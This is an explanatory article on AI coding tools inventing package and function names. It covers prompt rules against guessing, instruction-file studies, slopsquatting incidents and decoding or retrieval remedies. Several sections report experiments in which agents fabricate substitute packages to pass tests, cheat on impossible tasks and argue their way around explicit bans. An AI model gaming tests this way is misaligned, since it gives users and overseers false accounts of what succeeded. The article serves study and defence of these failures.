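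Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score in software engineering in 2025. Artificial Analysis now also compares models' net scores by programming language, relative to other models. These comparisons don't show whether a model scored higher by guessing less or by answering more questions correctly. The overall rates may also understate guessing in code, because a model is still expected to complete the program when it is uncertain about one name.

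## Written rules against guessing in coding tools and agents

Programmers who can't retrain a model often write rules for it in the request, a system prompt, or an instruction file that an agent loads with the project. *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, a newsletter article for developers, gives "You do not hallucinate. Make no mistakes." as an example of such a rule. The article calls this wording useless and recommends telling the model to flag any package it is unsure about, but provides no measurements of either instruction.

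### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

Model developers suggest more specific rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model, recommends telling an agent to read the files when it is unsure what they contain or how the code is organized, with the warning "do NOT guess or make up an answer". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, has a similar rule that begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened".

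Both rules tell the model to look something up. Other recommended lines tell it to admit that it can't answer, or to make an assumption and say so, as in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*:

| What the model should do | Wording | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Check | "use your tools to read files and gather the relevant information" | OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 |
| Check | "you MUST read the file before answering" | Anthropic |
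| Admit it can't answer | "I don't have the information needed to answer that" | OpenAI, for questions about supplied documents |
| Admit it can't finish | "please inform me rather than working around them" | Anthropic, for infeasible tasks and faulty tests |
| Assume and disclose | "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them" | OpenAI, for GPT-6.2 |

A rule that tells a model to check instead of guessing can lead it to information it lacked, while a rule that tells it to admit ignorance works only if it can recognize that it doesn't know. An agent's log also shows whether it checked, for example by opening a file.

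But these rules only require an agent to check what it can open. An agent could read every file in a project and still add a package that does not exist, because the project's files do not list everything on PyPI. A chatbot without tools cannot follow such a rule. Anthropic's version also exempts claims the model is certain of, although models' confidence in their code is often a poor guide to whether the code is right.

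None of the sample prompts for GPT-6.2 forbids guessing. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a request is unclear, but most of the advice on completing tasks encourages the model to continue. It should stop if it is "concretely blocked" or about to do something irreversible. A guessed function name is easy to change later, but the effects of guessing a package name may be irreversible because installing a package can run its author's code immediately.

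Rules can also cause models to make things up. OpenAI warns that if a rule says a model must call a tool before replying, the model may invent the tool's inputs when it lacks the information. It suggests adding a line that tells the model to ask the user for what is missing.

Anthropic has recently moved towards fewer rules. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted rules it quotes concern code comments and planning documents, so the result does not show whether a rule against guessing still helps.

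### The gain OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1

OpenAI reported that three instructions together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by "close to 20%". They told the model to keep going until the problem was solved, to use tools instead of guessing ("do NOT guess"), and to plan before each action.

OpenAI does not specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score. If the 55% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1 is the score with the reminders, the score without them would be about 35% in the first case and 46% in the second.

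The total gain does not show how much the line about guessing contributed. The reminder to keep going could account for most of the gain, because an agent that stops early usually leaves the problem unsolved. The line about guessing could have helped, done nothing or done slight harm. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same prompt with and without that line. OpenAI reports a separate figure only for planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%.

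The benchmark also measures only whether problems are solved, so an agent that invents a function, sees the error and corrects it gets full credit. A higher score could therefore come from correcting errors better rather than inventing fewer names.

OpenAI published the prompt it used to get its highest score on this benchmark. The prompt does not include the line about guessing, but it does include an instruction to read the relevant code before editing. It also includes the instruction "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem", which leaves an agent no acceptable way to report that something is missing. According to OpenAI, when instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt.

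### Instruction files in repositories

Many projects keep their rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Claude Code uses one called CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such files. The files usually describe how to build and test the software and which conventions to follow.

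Developers also use rule files to respond to mistakes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% said they changed their rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition. It also cites a study of 1,867 projects in which the files more than tripled in length on average over their lifetimes.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files help agents complete tasks. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter open model. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could be due to chance. Files written by the models lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by more than 20%.

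The files did change how the agents worked. With one present, agents read more files and ran more tests. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But they did not solve noticeably more tasks or reach the relevant code any sooner.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found similar results with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without an instruction file and 25 of 45 with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30 of 51 runs without a file and 29 of 51 with one. Khatri examined near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill at the task rather than facts about the project. For example, one agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure.

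His experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. He calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true improvement of 30 percentage points. One specific warning did seem to change behaviour. Claude Code ran the full set of tests 2.4 times per attempt when an AGENTS.md file included a warning that they took more than 20 minutes, and 3.7 times without the file.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report a much larger effect, a gain of 13.8 percentage points on a selected subset of SWE-bench Verified. But randomly chosen rules helped as much as rules chosen by experts. So if an agent improves after somebody adds "do not guess", the rule's content may not be the reason. A fair test would compare that rule with an unrelated one.

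In the same study, every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that did harm was a positive instruction, such as "follow code style". This is some evidence for wording rules as bans, but weaker evidence for a ban on guessing, because an agent can easily tell when it is about to edit unrelated code but may mistake a guess for knowledge.

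### How reliably models obey

Written rules affect behaviour, even in small models. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), deleting a rule from a skill lowered compliance with that rule by 27 to 33 percentage points in each of eight open models. Deleting a rule that duplicated another lowered compliance by only 12 points.

Agents can still follow written rules poorly. *TellOnce* (2026) gave agents rules learned from users' earlier corrections. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 violated 84.7% of these preferences when it received the relevant rules as text, and 68.8% when software also checked its work and intervened. The other two models violated about half of the preferences with text alone and 35–39% with the checks.

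Agents may also become less likely to follow a rule during a long session. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) describes research in which agents complied less often as they wrote more code. If this applies to a ban on guessing, agents would be least likely to follow it late in a large task, when they may have to keep track of many names from different libraries.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures by agents that edited his collection of documents and scripts. In 20 of them, an agent stated a wrong fact. After a fix, the same kind of mistake recurred in ten of those cases and clearly did not recur in one, while the outcome of the other nine was unknown. These results do not directly measure how well written rules work, because many of his fixes corrected a document or added an automatic check instead.

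He also repeated five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks and avoided the mistake in three of them even without the fix. One of those three fixes was a written rule. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rule about estimating task time made no difference to its overestimates. Anyone who adds a rule and then switches to a newer model could easily credit the rule with an improvement that came from the model.

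### A package that the agent could not obtain

Matter's agents nearly always wrote a substitute for a package they could not obtain, such as one on a company's private server, when no rule forbade this. In the same small student project at Uppsala University, he tested whether a written rule would stop them. The agents had no honest way to pass the software's tests, so he counted every pass as a fabrication.

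The agents had the right name and deliberately replaced the package after they tried and failed to install it, which is different from misremembering a name. A rule against doing so should be easier to follow than a rule against guessing, because it does not require the model to detect a gap in its memory.

Matter's rule had two sentences. One prohibited getting around a missing package by writing or imitating it. The other said that the correct outcome was to report that the setup was impossible. He tried the rule in two places with SetupX, an existing agent for setting up software, running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus:

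| Place | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's prompt | 16 of 16 fabricated | 15 of 24 fabricated |
| Project's documentation | 24 of 24 fabricated | 21 of 24 fabricated |

Putting the rule in the prompt made a real difference, but the agent refused to fabricate in only five of the other nine runs and ran out of steps in four. The difference when the rule was in the documentation could be due to chance. Many agents never opened the file, CONTRIBUTING.md.

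Matter then showed the agents that file at the start. They fabricated in nine of 12 runs with the rule in the file, and in all 12 with the rule in the prompt. The latter result is worse than the 15 of 24 in the first test, which used the same wording. This may be because the file explained where the package normally came from, which some agents used as an excuse. In one run where the file was not shown at the start, the agent opened it, recalled the ban, and noted that the package was normally installed in advance. It then wrote the package itself and called this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

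Another agent quoted the rule and acknowledged that it should report failure, but in the same reply decided that writing the package did not count as imitation because the project needed it. Such notes do not prove why an agent acted, as Matter points out, but they show that these agents had not overlooked the rule.

### A rule with a way to stop

Matter next built a simpler agent to test rules and ways of reporting separately. It had a tool for running commands and another for finishing with an explanation. Some versions also had a dedicated tool for reporting a problem. He used two projects with an unobtainable package and ran each version 16 times with Qwen3.5 Plus and 16 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the numbers of runs that fabricated:

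| What Matter added | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against gaming the tests | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names package substitutes | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names package substitutes, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

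Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a rule. The general policy mentioned fake data, but both models still wrote a fake package. Naming the forbidden act helped much more, especially when combined with a way to report the problem.

With only the direct rule against fabricating, Qwen fabricated in three runs, and in the other 13 it kept trying without fabricating until it reached the 60-step limit. When it also had the reporting tool, which ended the run when used, it reported failure in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

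Zero fabrications in 16 runs is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Qwen's drop from three fabrications to zero could also be chance. Matter did not test the direct rule and reporting tool without the automatic ending, so it is unclear how much the ending contributed.

The rules did not seem to make the agents give up too easily. In all eight runs of every version, the agents set up a third project, which had all the necessary parts, and never filed a report about it. That project came with working setup instructions, so it was not a hard test of false alarms.

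Two larger studies that Matter summarises also found that agents cheat less when they can report a problem or ask for help. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), telling GPT-5 to stop and report tests that contradicted the specification reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in real projects. Letting the agent ask for human help reduced cheating on the real-project tasks to 9%. In Francesca Gomez's 2026 study of eight models, cheating fell from 23.6% to 16.9% with a simple instruction not to cheat, 15.0% with a reporting tool, 9.7% with a written policy, and 5.3% with both the tool and the policy.

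### When the rule conflicts with the goal

An agent that must make tests pass has a reason to fabricate when it can't pass them honestly. Softening that goal in one sentence did not reduce fabrication. Matter asked some agents to make the tests pass and others only to report whether they passed, and under each wording the agents fabricated in all 24 runs with a missing package.

He then added the direct rule and a way of reporting to SetupX and to Repo2Run, another existing agent. Both ran on Qwen3.5 Plus, and a report ended the run. At first, the agent had to report by writing a command in its text reply. In later versions it could select reporting from a list of tools, as in Matter's own agent:

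| Version | Fabricated | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| **SetupX** | | |
| Original | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Rule, reporting by text | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Rule, reporting by tool | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| **Repo2Run** | | |
| Original | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Rule, reporting by text | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Rule, reporting by tool | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Rule, reporting by tool, different main prompt | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

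The rule had the same wording throughout. In Repo2Run it had little effect until Matter replaced a main prompt that strongly emphasised passing the tests and removed a reminder to pass them after every step. This suggests that the emphasis on passing the tests had weakened the rule's effect. He made both changes together, and the new prompt was also shorter, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

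A company could therefore paste the same rule into two coding tools and get opposite results. The sample prompt for GPT-4.1 forbids an agent to stop before the problem is solved, which puts the same kind of pressure on it as Repo2Run did. Anthropic's line about infeasible tasks at least lets the agent report that a task is infeasible, though Anthropic gives no figures for the line's effect.

Matter's results may also apply to an agent that has invented a package name. Once the install command fails, the agent is in a similar position because it can't obtain the package or pass the tests. A ban on substitutes and a tool for reporting the problem might then lead it to tell the user, even if no rule had stopped it from inventing the name. Neither would help if an attacker had already registered the name, because the install could then succeed.

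## What has happened outside the laboratory

Counting invented names does not measure how much harm they cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented methods and libraries are the least harmful errors a language model makes. A program that calls a nonexistent method normally stops with an error when someone runs it. The user can then fix the call or paste the error into the chat, and an agent that runs its own code can often correct the mistake without help. A false statement in an essay triggers no error, so a reader has to notice it and look it up.

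Willison was answering programmers who had lost confidence in chatbots after seeing one invent a library. He worried more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, because clear variable names and convincing comments can make it look finished. A reply he posted the same day suggested that invented libraries disturb people because a human making that error would seem almost unforgivably careless.

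Survey evidence loosely fits his ranking. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), their most common complaint, chosen by 66%, was AI solutions that are almost right. More distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). "Almost right" describes a subtle bug better than a package that fails to install, though it could also describe a program with one invented parameter. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all developers.

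One developer, Schipper, found a similar result in his records. In August 2026, his agents proposed 121 install commands containing 34 different package names. He looked up all 34, and the only one missing from the registries was a package of his own that he had never published. The agents had apparently invented none of the names, but with so few names, the true share of invented ones could still be close to 10%.

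### Wrong packages and false descriptions

Running an install command does not reveal a mistake if the name belongs to some other package. Besides `tabula`, Schipper found three more names of this kind on PyPI in September 2026:

| Name in the install command | What PyPI has under that name | Package the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py` |
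| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai` |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `pil` | A long-dormant package | `pillow` |

Running the finished program would still expose some of these errors. A formatter for text tables cannot read a PDF file, so the program should stop when it first tries to read one. But Python would report a missing function rather than a wrong package, so the programmer might waste time looking for another function. An outdated package is harder to spot because much of it may still work.

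In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) suggest that models often recommend such packages. They gave 300 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a larger Llama model as a backup. About a third of the requests were designed to provoke inventions. Their software flagged package names as hallucinated 179 times, and in half of those cases the name was on PyPI.

That share is probably too high. The software collects names from import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` or `skimage`, which are also the correct import names (with `PIL` in capitals) of the packages the model probably meant. The software translates an import name into a package name only when PyPI has no package by that name, so it could flag a correct line such as `import tabula`.

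Running the code is least useful for detecting a hallucination when only the code's description is false, as in 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues counted. Willison's argument does not cover these cases, because he was writing about references to things that do not exist. He does advise programmers to test code by hand even if it runs without errors. For a program described in its comments as using constant memory, that would mean measuring its memory use as well as checking its output.

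### Slopsquatting

Willison's argument also depends on the invented package never becoming real. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the name first and publishes a malicious package under it. The package can copy passwords and access keys as soon as a person or an agent installs it, before anyone runs the program.

Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces the word "slopsquatting" to a conversation he had in April 2025 with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing how a registry's records of failed requests could reveal which nonexistent packages developers were trying to install. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already described the attack in 2023.

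Lanyado also tested whether people would install such a package. Models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, although the right package is `huggingface_hub` with an optional extra. In January 2024 he published a harmless package under the invented name, and it received about 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

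The experiment shows that a wrong name can attract many installs, but not that a chatbot caused each one. Some people may have followed Alibaba's instructions, and others may have guessed the name because the real package provided a command called `huggingface-cli`. Automated builds can also download the same package repeatedly.

Willison (2024) described Lanyado's experiment on his own site 11 months before he made his argument, and he posted a definition of slopsquatting six weeks after it. He mentioned neither the experiment nor slopsquatting in the argument, which is still a good account of what happens when nobody has registered the invented package name.

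### One mistake in 237 repositories

In January 2026 Eriksen, a security researcher, found an invented package, `react-codeshift`, that had spread without anyone planning it. He came across it while searching GitHub for npx commands that referred to unpublished npm packages, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The npx tool downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it. Eriksen works for Aikido Security, which sells protection against malicious packages.

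Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a change made to a GitHub project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills (instruction files for agents) that a language model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of them included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. Eriksen concludes that the model blended the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

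By the time he registered the name himself, on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project. All of them go back to the same source, so the count measures how widely people copied one mistake, not how often models make it. About 100 were copies of the original project that kept the file in the same place, one user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

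Eriksen published an empty package, so nobody came to harm. These were its daily downloads:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | about 74 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

He says a newly claimed name typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill. This is plausible, but the counts do not show who downloaded the package, and those five days had only 12 downloads.

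For three months before that, anyone who ran the command would have received an error, yet the command stayed in the copies. Perhaps few people ran it, or those who did worked around the error without correcting the file. An error can protect the person who sees it while the invented name stays in the file for the next user.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported a related problem in August 2026. Researchers found that files for AI tools on 120 internet domains referred to unclaimed names, and agents had installed suspicious code inside company networks. Such references can come from outdated documentation as well as hallucinations.

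### Malicious packages and uncertain motives

It is hard to prove that someone chose a package name because models invent it. In October 2025, Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* described 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads that secretly collected data from developers' computers. One was `unused-imports`, which resembles the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security says that the names exploit hallucinations and that victims installed the packages because AI recommended them, but it gives no example of a chatbot doing so.

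Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from the same source. They suggest that some of the names rely on developers leaving out a prefix such as `@graphql-codegen/`, a mistake people could also make without a chatbot. Other names imitated a company's private packages, which is a different kind of attack.

The publisher later told Misal and Raj that he had no malicious intent and wanted to show organisations that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj had pointed out that the packages collected far more data than such a demonstration needed, and that nothing in them mentioned research. After the publisher removed the data-collecting code, they softened the wording of their report. They found no sign that the packages had sent out actual passwords or keys.

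Such research may account for many of the packages on public lists of malware. According to OpenSourceMalware, people seeking rewards for finding security flaws were responsible for 25–41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database, between October 2024 and January 2025. Durnas also concedes that nobody can prove why attackers chose names that look like slopsquatting. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week, by people or automated systems.

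### How many invented names people register

Churilov avoided the question of motive by counting registrations. On 30 April 2026 he accidentally published his list of names that all five of his models had invented, and it stayed public until 7 November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. If it does, people should have registered the names on the list more often than similar unpublished names. He fixed the method before he checked the registries.

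| Invented names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|
| **All names** | |
| Published | 1 of 104 (1.0%) |
| Unpublished | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |
| **Main comparison** | |
| Published | 0 of 87 (0%) |
| Unpublished, invented by exactly four models | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |

The main comparison uses groups of names of similar length and frequency. It shows no detectable effect of publication on the registration rate, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

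This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads and one public copy, so attackers may never have seen it. Many of the published names were also unavailable to register. PyPI's security team had told him that outsiders could register only 41 of the 109 Python names he originally reported, but he had no such review of the comparison names.

The overall rate of about 1% is also hard to interpret, because people constantly register new packages and some would have chosen these names anyway. The study did not compare these names with equally plausible ones that no model had invented, which would have shown whether hallucinations attract registrations.

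Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 registered packages. Of the other three, one had carried malware until npm removed it, one was a placeholder that its publisher said was meant to reserve the name, and one was empty. The number of malicious packages among the 25 could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 23.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them after the registry has removed the malware. The npm names are less attractive targets than this implies because npm has put its own placeholder under each name. When the security company Socket reviewed his original list, it judged a name with such a placeholder to be unexploitable.

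*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes two more registrations. The models in the study produced the names of both packages, although the packages were registered on PyPI within the 180 days before 23 May 2026, well after the models' training data ended. Neither package listed an author, which is suspicious but does not prove that they were malicious. The paper presents them as evidence that such cases occur, not as an estimate of how often.

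Models can also misidentify the source of real software. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending code repositories, though the test covered only six models and about ten such repositories.

### Why nobody can count the installs

Registering an invented package name does no harm until somebody installs the package, and there is no good count of the installs that hallucinations cause. Larson told The Register that these installs are difficult, and likely impossible, to quantify without more transparency (*LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, 2025).

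A registry can record that someone requested a package, but not whether the name came from a chatbot, a tutorial or a typing error. The records of failed requests that Nesbitt and Larson discussed would show often requested names that are missing from the registry, but those names would include misspellings and companies' private packages.

Incident reports can establish that something happened, but the number of reports is a poor measure of a programmer's risk. A programmer who sees an install fail usually just corrects the name, so the harmless errors Willison had in mind leave almost no public record. A successful theft may also go unreported because the victim never notices it. Many of the published cases come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to look for striking examples.

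### Invented functions in bug reports

People also report flaws in invented functions to software developers. In May 2025, someone reported a security flaw in a function that does not exist in curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. The report included output from a debugging session that never took place. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told a conference that he had wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Willison's remedy works only if somebody actually runs the code, and in this case the evidence of running it was also invented.

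Curl offered between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine vulnerability. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real one had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. That decline reflects every kind of bad report, not just those citing invented functions. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Curl ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

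Report quality then recovered. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) stated in April that 15–16% of reports again described real vulnerabilities, although they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Developers from many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. His later post *ignore the slop* reported that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI had played some part in every recent report.

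Better AI tools probably explain much of the change. Ending the payments may also have helped, but the early figures in February suggested it had made little difference. Recent reports often include a small program that curl's developers can run to trigger the flaw.

Mistakes still occur, but of a different kind. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos analysed curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned and one was an ordinary bug. The model had wrongly classed real behaviour as vulnerabilities, whereas the report from 2025 had described a function that did not exist.

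## Retrieval, registry checks and other remedies compared with prompt wording

An instruction not to guess leaves the model to judge for itself what exists. Most other remedies bring in outside facts, such as a registry's list of names or the result of running the code, or change the model itself. They act at different points:

| When it acts | Remedies | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes | Retrieval of package names or documentation | Anyone who controls the prompt |
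| While the model writes | Blocking or reweighting possible next tokens | Whoever runs the model |
| After the model has written | Self-review, registry lookup, static analysis, compiling, testing | Anyone who has the code |
| In the model's weights | Fine-tuning, editing | Whoever can retrain the model |

People who use ChatGPT through its website cannot block its tokens or edit its weights, so they cannot achieve some of the strongest results below.

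### The remedies tested in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. For retrieval, they had another model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. This produced 65,000 short statements linking a package to a topic, and each request included the five statements closest to it. For self-review, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it answered that any were not, they had it try again with an instruction to avoid them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they retrained each model on 560,000 earlier answers after removing the invented packages.

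These are the mention-level rates:

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Self-review | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-review hardly helped CodeLlama, because the model tended to label any package valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The paper's abstract says the remedies maintained code quality, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's success rate falling by half. *PackMonitor* reports an even larger loss for the fine-tuned CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. The models may have got worse because the training examples ended in lists of packages, not programs.

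### Seven remedies on the same requests

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven remedies on eight small open models. Each model received 1,000 requests for useful packages in each of four languages: Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The researchers then repeated the test with requests that told the model to install and use a package that does not exist. The averages below give equal weight to each of the 32 combinations of model and language, and follow from the published mention-level rates:

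| Remedy | What it does | Ordinary requests | Planted names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Draws each token at random from the 50 likeliest, according to their probabilities | 30% | 73% |
| Retrieval | Adds five packages from the registry to the prompt | 18% | 59% |
| Self-review | Has the model check and revise its list up to five times | 26% | 60% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the likeliest token | 26% | 75% |
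| Nudging | Lets a second model supply a token when the first is unsure | 27% | 74% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates above a weaker one | 30% | 75% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens whose scores rise between the model's early and late layers | 38% | 85% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa's comparison only at uncertain tokens | 34% | 81% |

According to the paper's abstract, retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations. The detailed results show a reduction in 24, and retrieval had the lowest rate of any method in 19. Nearly all the failures were in JavaScript, where retrieval made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average from 23% to 36%. The smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 34% to 61%, even though its prompt contained packages from the registry. The researchers say that their npm index or its settings need checking.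 In Rust, retrieval cut the average from 38% to 13%. The quality of the index evidently matters a great deal, and retrieval from a poor one can raise the rate.

The average improvement from greedy decoding came from the Gemma and Qwen models. For DeepSeek 6.7B and Llama 8B, the published greedy and default rates are identical to one decimal place in all four languages. Such a match is very unlikely because the default method picks tokens at random, so these figures may contain an error.

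### Why an empty answer must not count as success

A model that always returns an empty list never invents a package. To catch this, the researchers added a usefulness score. For each request they built a reference set, R, which contained the real package whose description had inspired the request and the real packages with the most similar descriptions. If G is the set of packages the model names and U is the part of G that is also in R, then

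precision = |U| / |G|

recall = |U| / |R|

usefulness = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An empty answer scores zero. With five packages in the reference set, three possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Share invented | Precision | Recall | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No packages | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Two packages, both in the set | 0% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Four packages: two in the set, one unrelated, one invented | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

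Greedy decoding had the highest average usefulness under all five ways of choosing the reference set, and the researchers concluded that it had the best average balance between usefulness and invention. But they compared only methods they had scored on both, and retrieval does not seem to have been among them, so the result doesn't show that greedy decoding is better than retrieval.

The score is also only a rough guide to whether a package suits the task, because a suitable package may be described in quite different words. When the reference set grew from one package to ten, average usefulness fell from 15.5 to 4.3 out of 100. One version used the packages that appeared in code the model wrote for the same request, so a model scores higher when it names the same packages both times, whether or not they were good choices.

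### When the request contains the invented name

When the prompt contained a made-up name, retrieval or self-review had the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. Retrieval did best with the weaker models and self-review with the stronger ones. Changing how the software picks tokens could hardly help, because the fictional name was already in the prompt and the model was likely to copy it.

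Even with retrieval, 59% of the packages the models named did not exist. The rates are also misleading in places, as the counts for two of the models show:

| Model and language | Remedy | Packages named | Invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | None | 578 | 423 | 73% |
| | Retrieval | 2,819 | 1,156 | 41% |
| Llama 8B, JavaScript | None | 1,657 | 1,328 | 80% |
| | Retrieval | 194 | 95 | 49% |

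DeepSeek's rate fell even though it gave nearly three times as many invented packages, because it also listed many more real ones. Llama gave 93% fewer invented packages, a much larger improvement than its rate suggests. An empty answer is a failure when a suitable package exists, but it may be reasonable when the requested package doesn't exist. The generation-level rate would be a better measure for planted names.

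### Permitting only names on a list

*PackMonitor* describes software that makes it impossible for a model to write an unlisted package name after `pip install`. The software watches the reply as the model writes it and does nothing until an install command appears in a block of code. From then on, it follows the letters of the package name through a stored map of all 706,618 names on PyPI. Before each token, it works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a listed name. It lets the name end only where a listed name ends. If the model gave token v the probability p(v), the new probability is

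p(v) / (sum of p over all tokens in A), if v is in A

0, if v is not in A

Suppose a model is writing a command to install Google's Protocol Buffers and has written `pip install google-`. It gives `protobuf` a probability of 60%, `cloud` 30% and `auth` 10%. If no listed name begins with `google-protobuf`, the software removes that option and the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The user will get a real package, but the right one is called `protobuf`, and the model can no longer produce that name after writing `google-`.

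The researchers tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 1,000 rounds of automatically generated requests. Between 1.8% and 11.6% of replies contained an invented package without the software, and none did with it. The absence of invented packages follows from the design, because the software permitted only names on the list that the researchers also used to decide which packages were real. They did not measure whether the packages suited the requests.

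Four of the models named only slightly fewer packages than before, so the software did not work by stopping them from naming packages. CodeLlama named about 50% more, but the results don't show whether the extra ones were useful.

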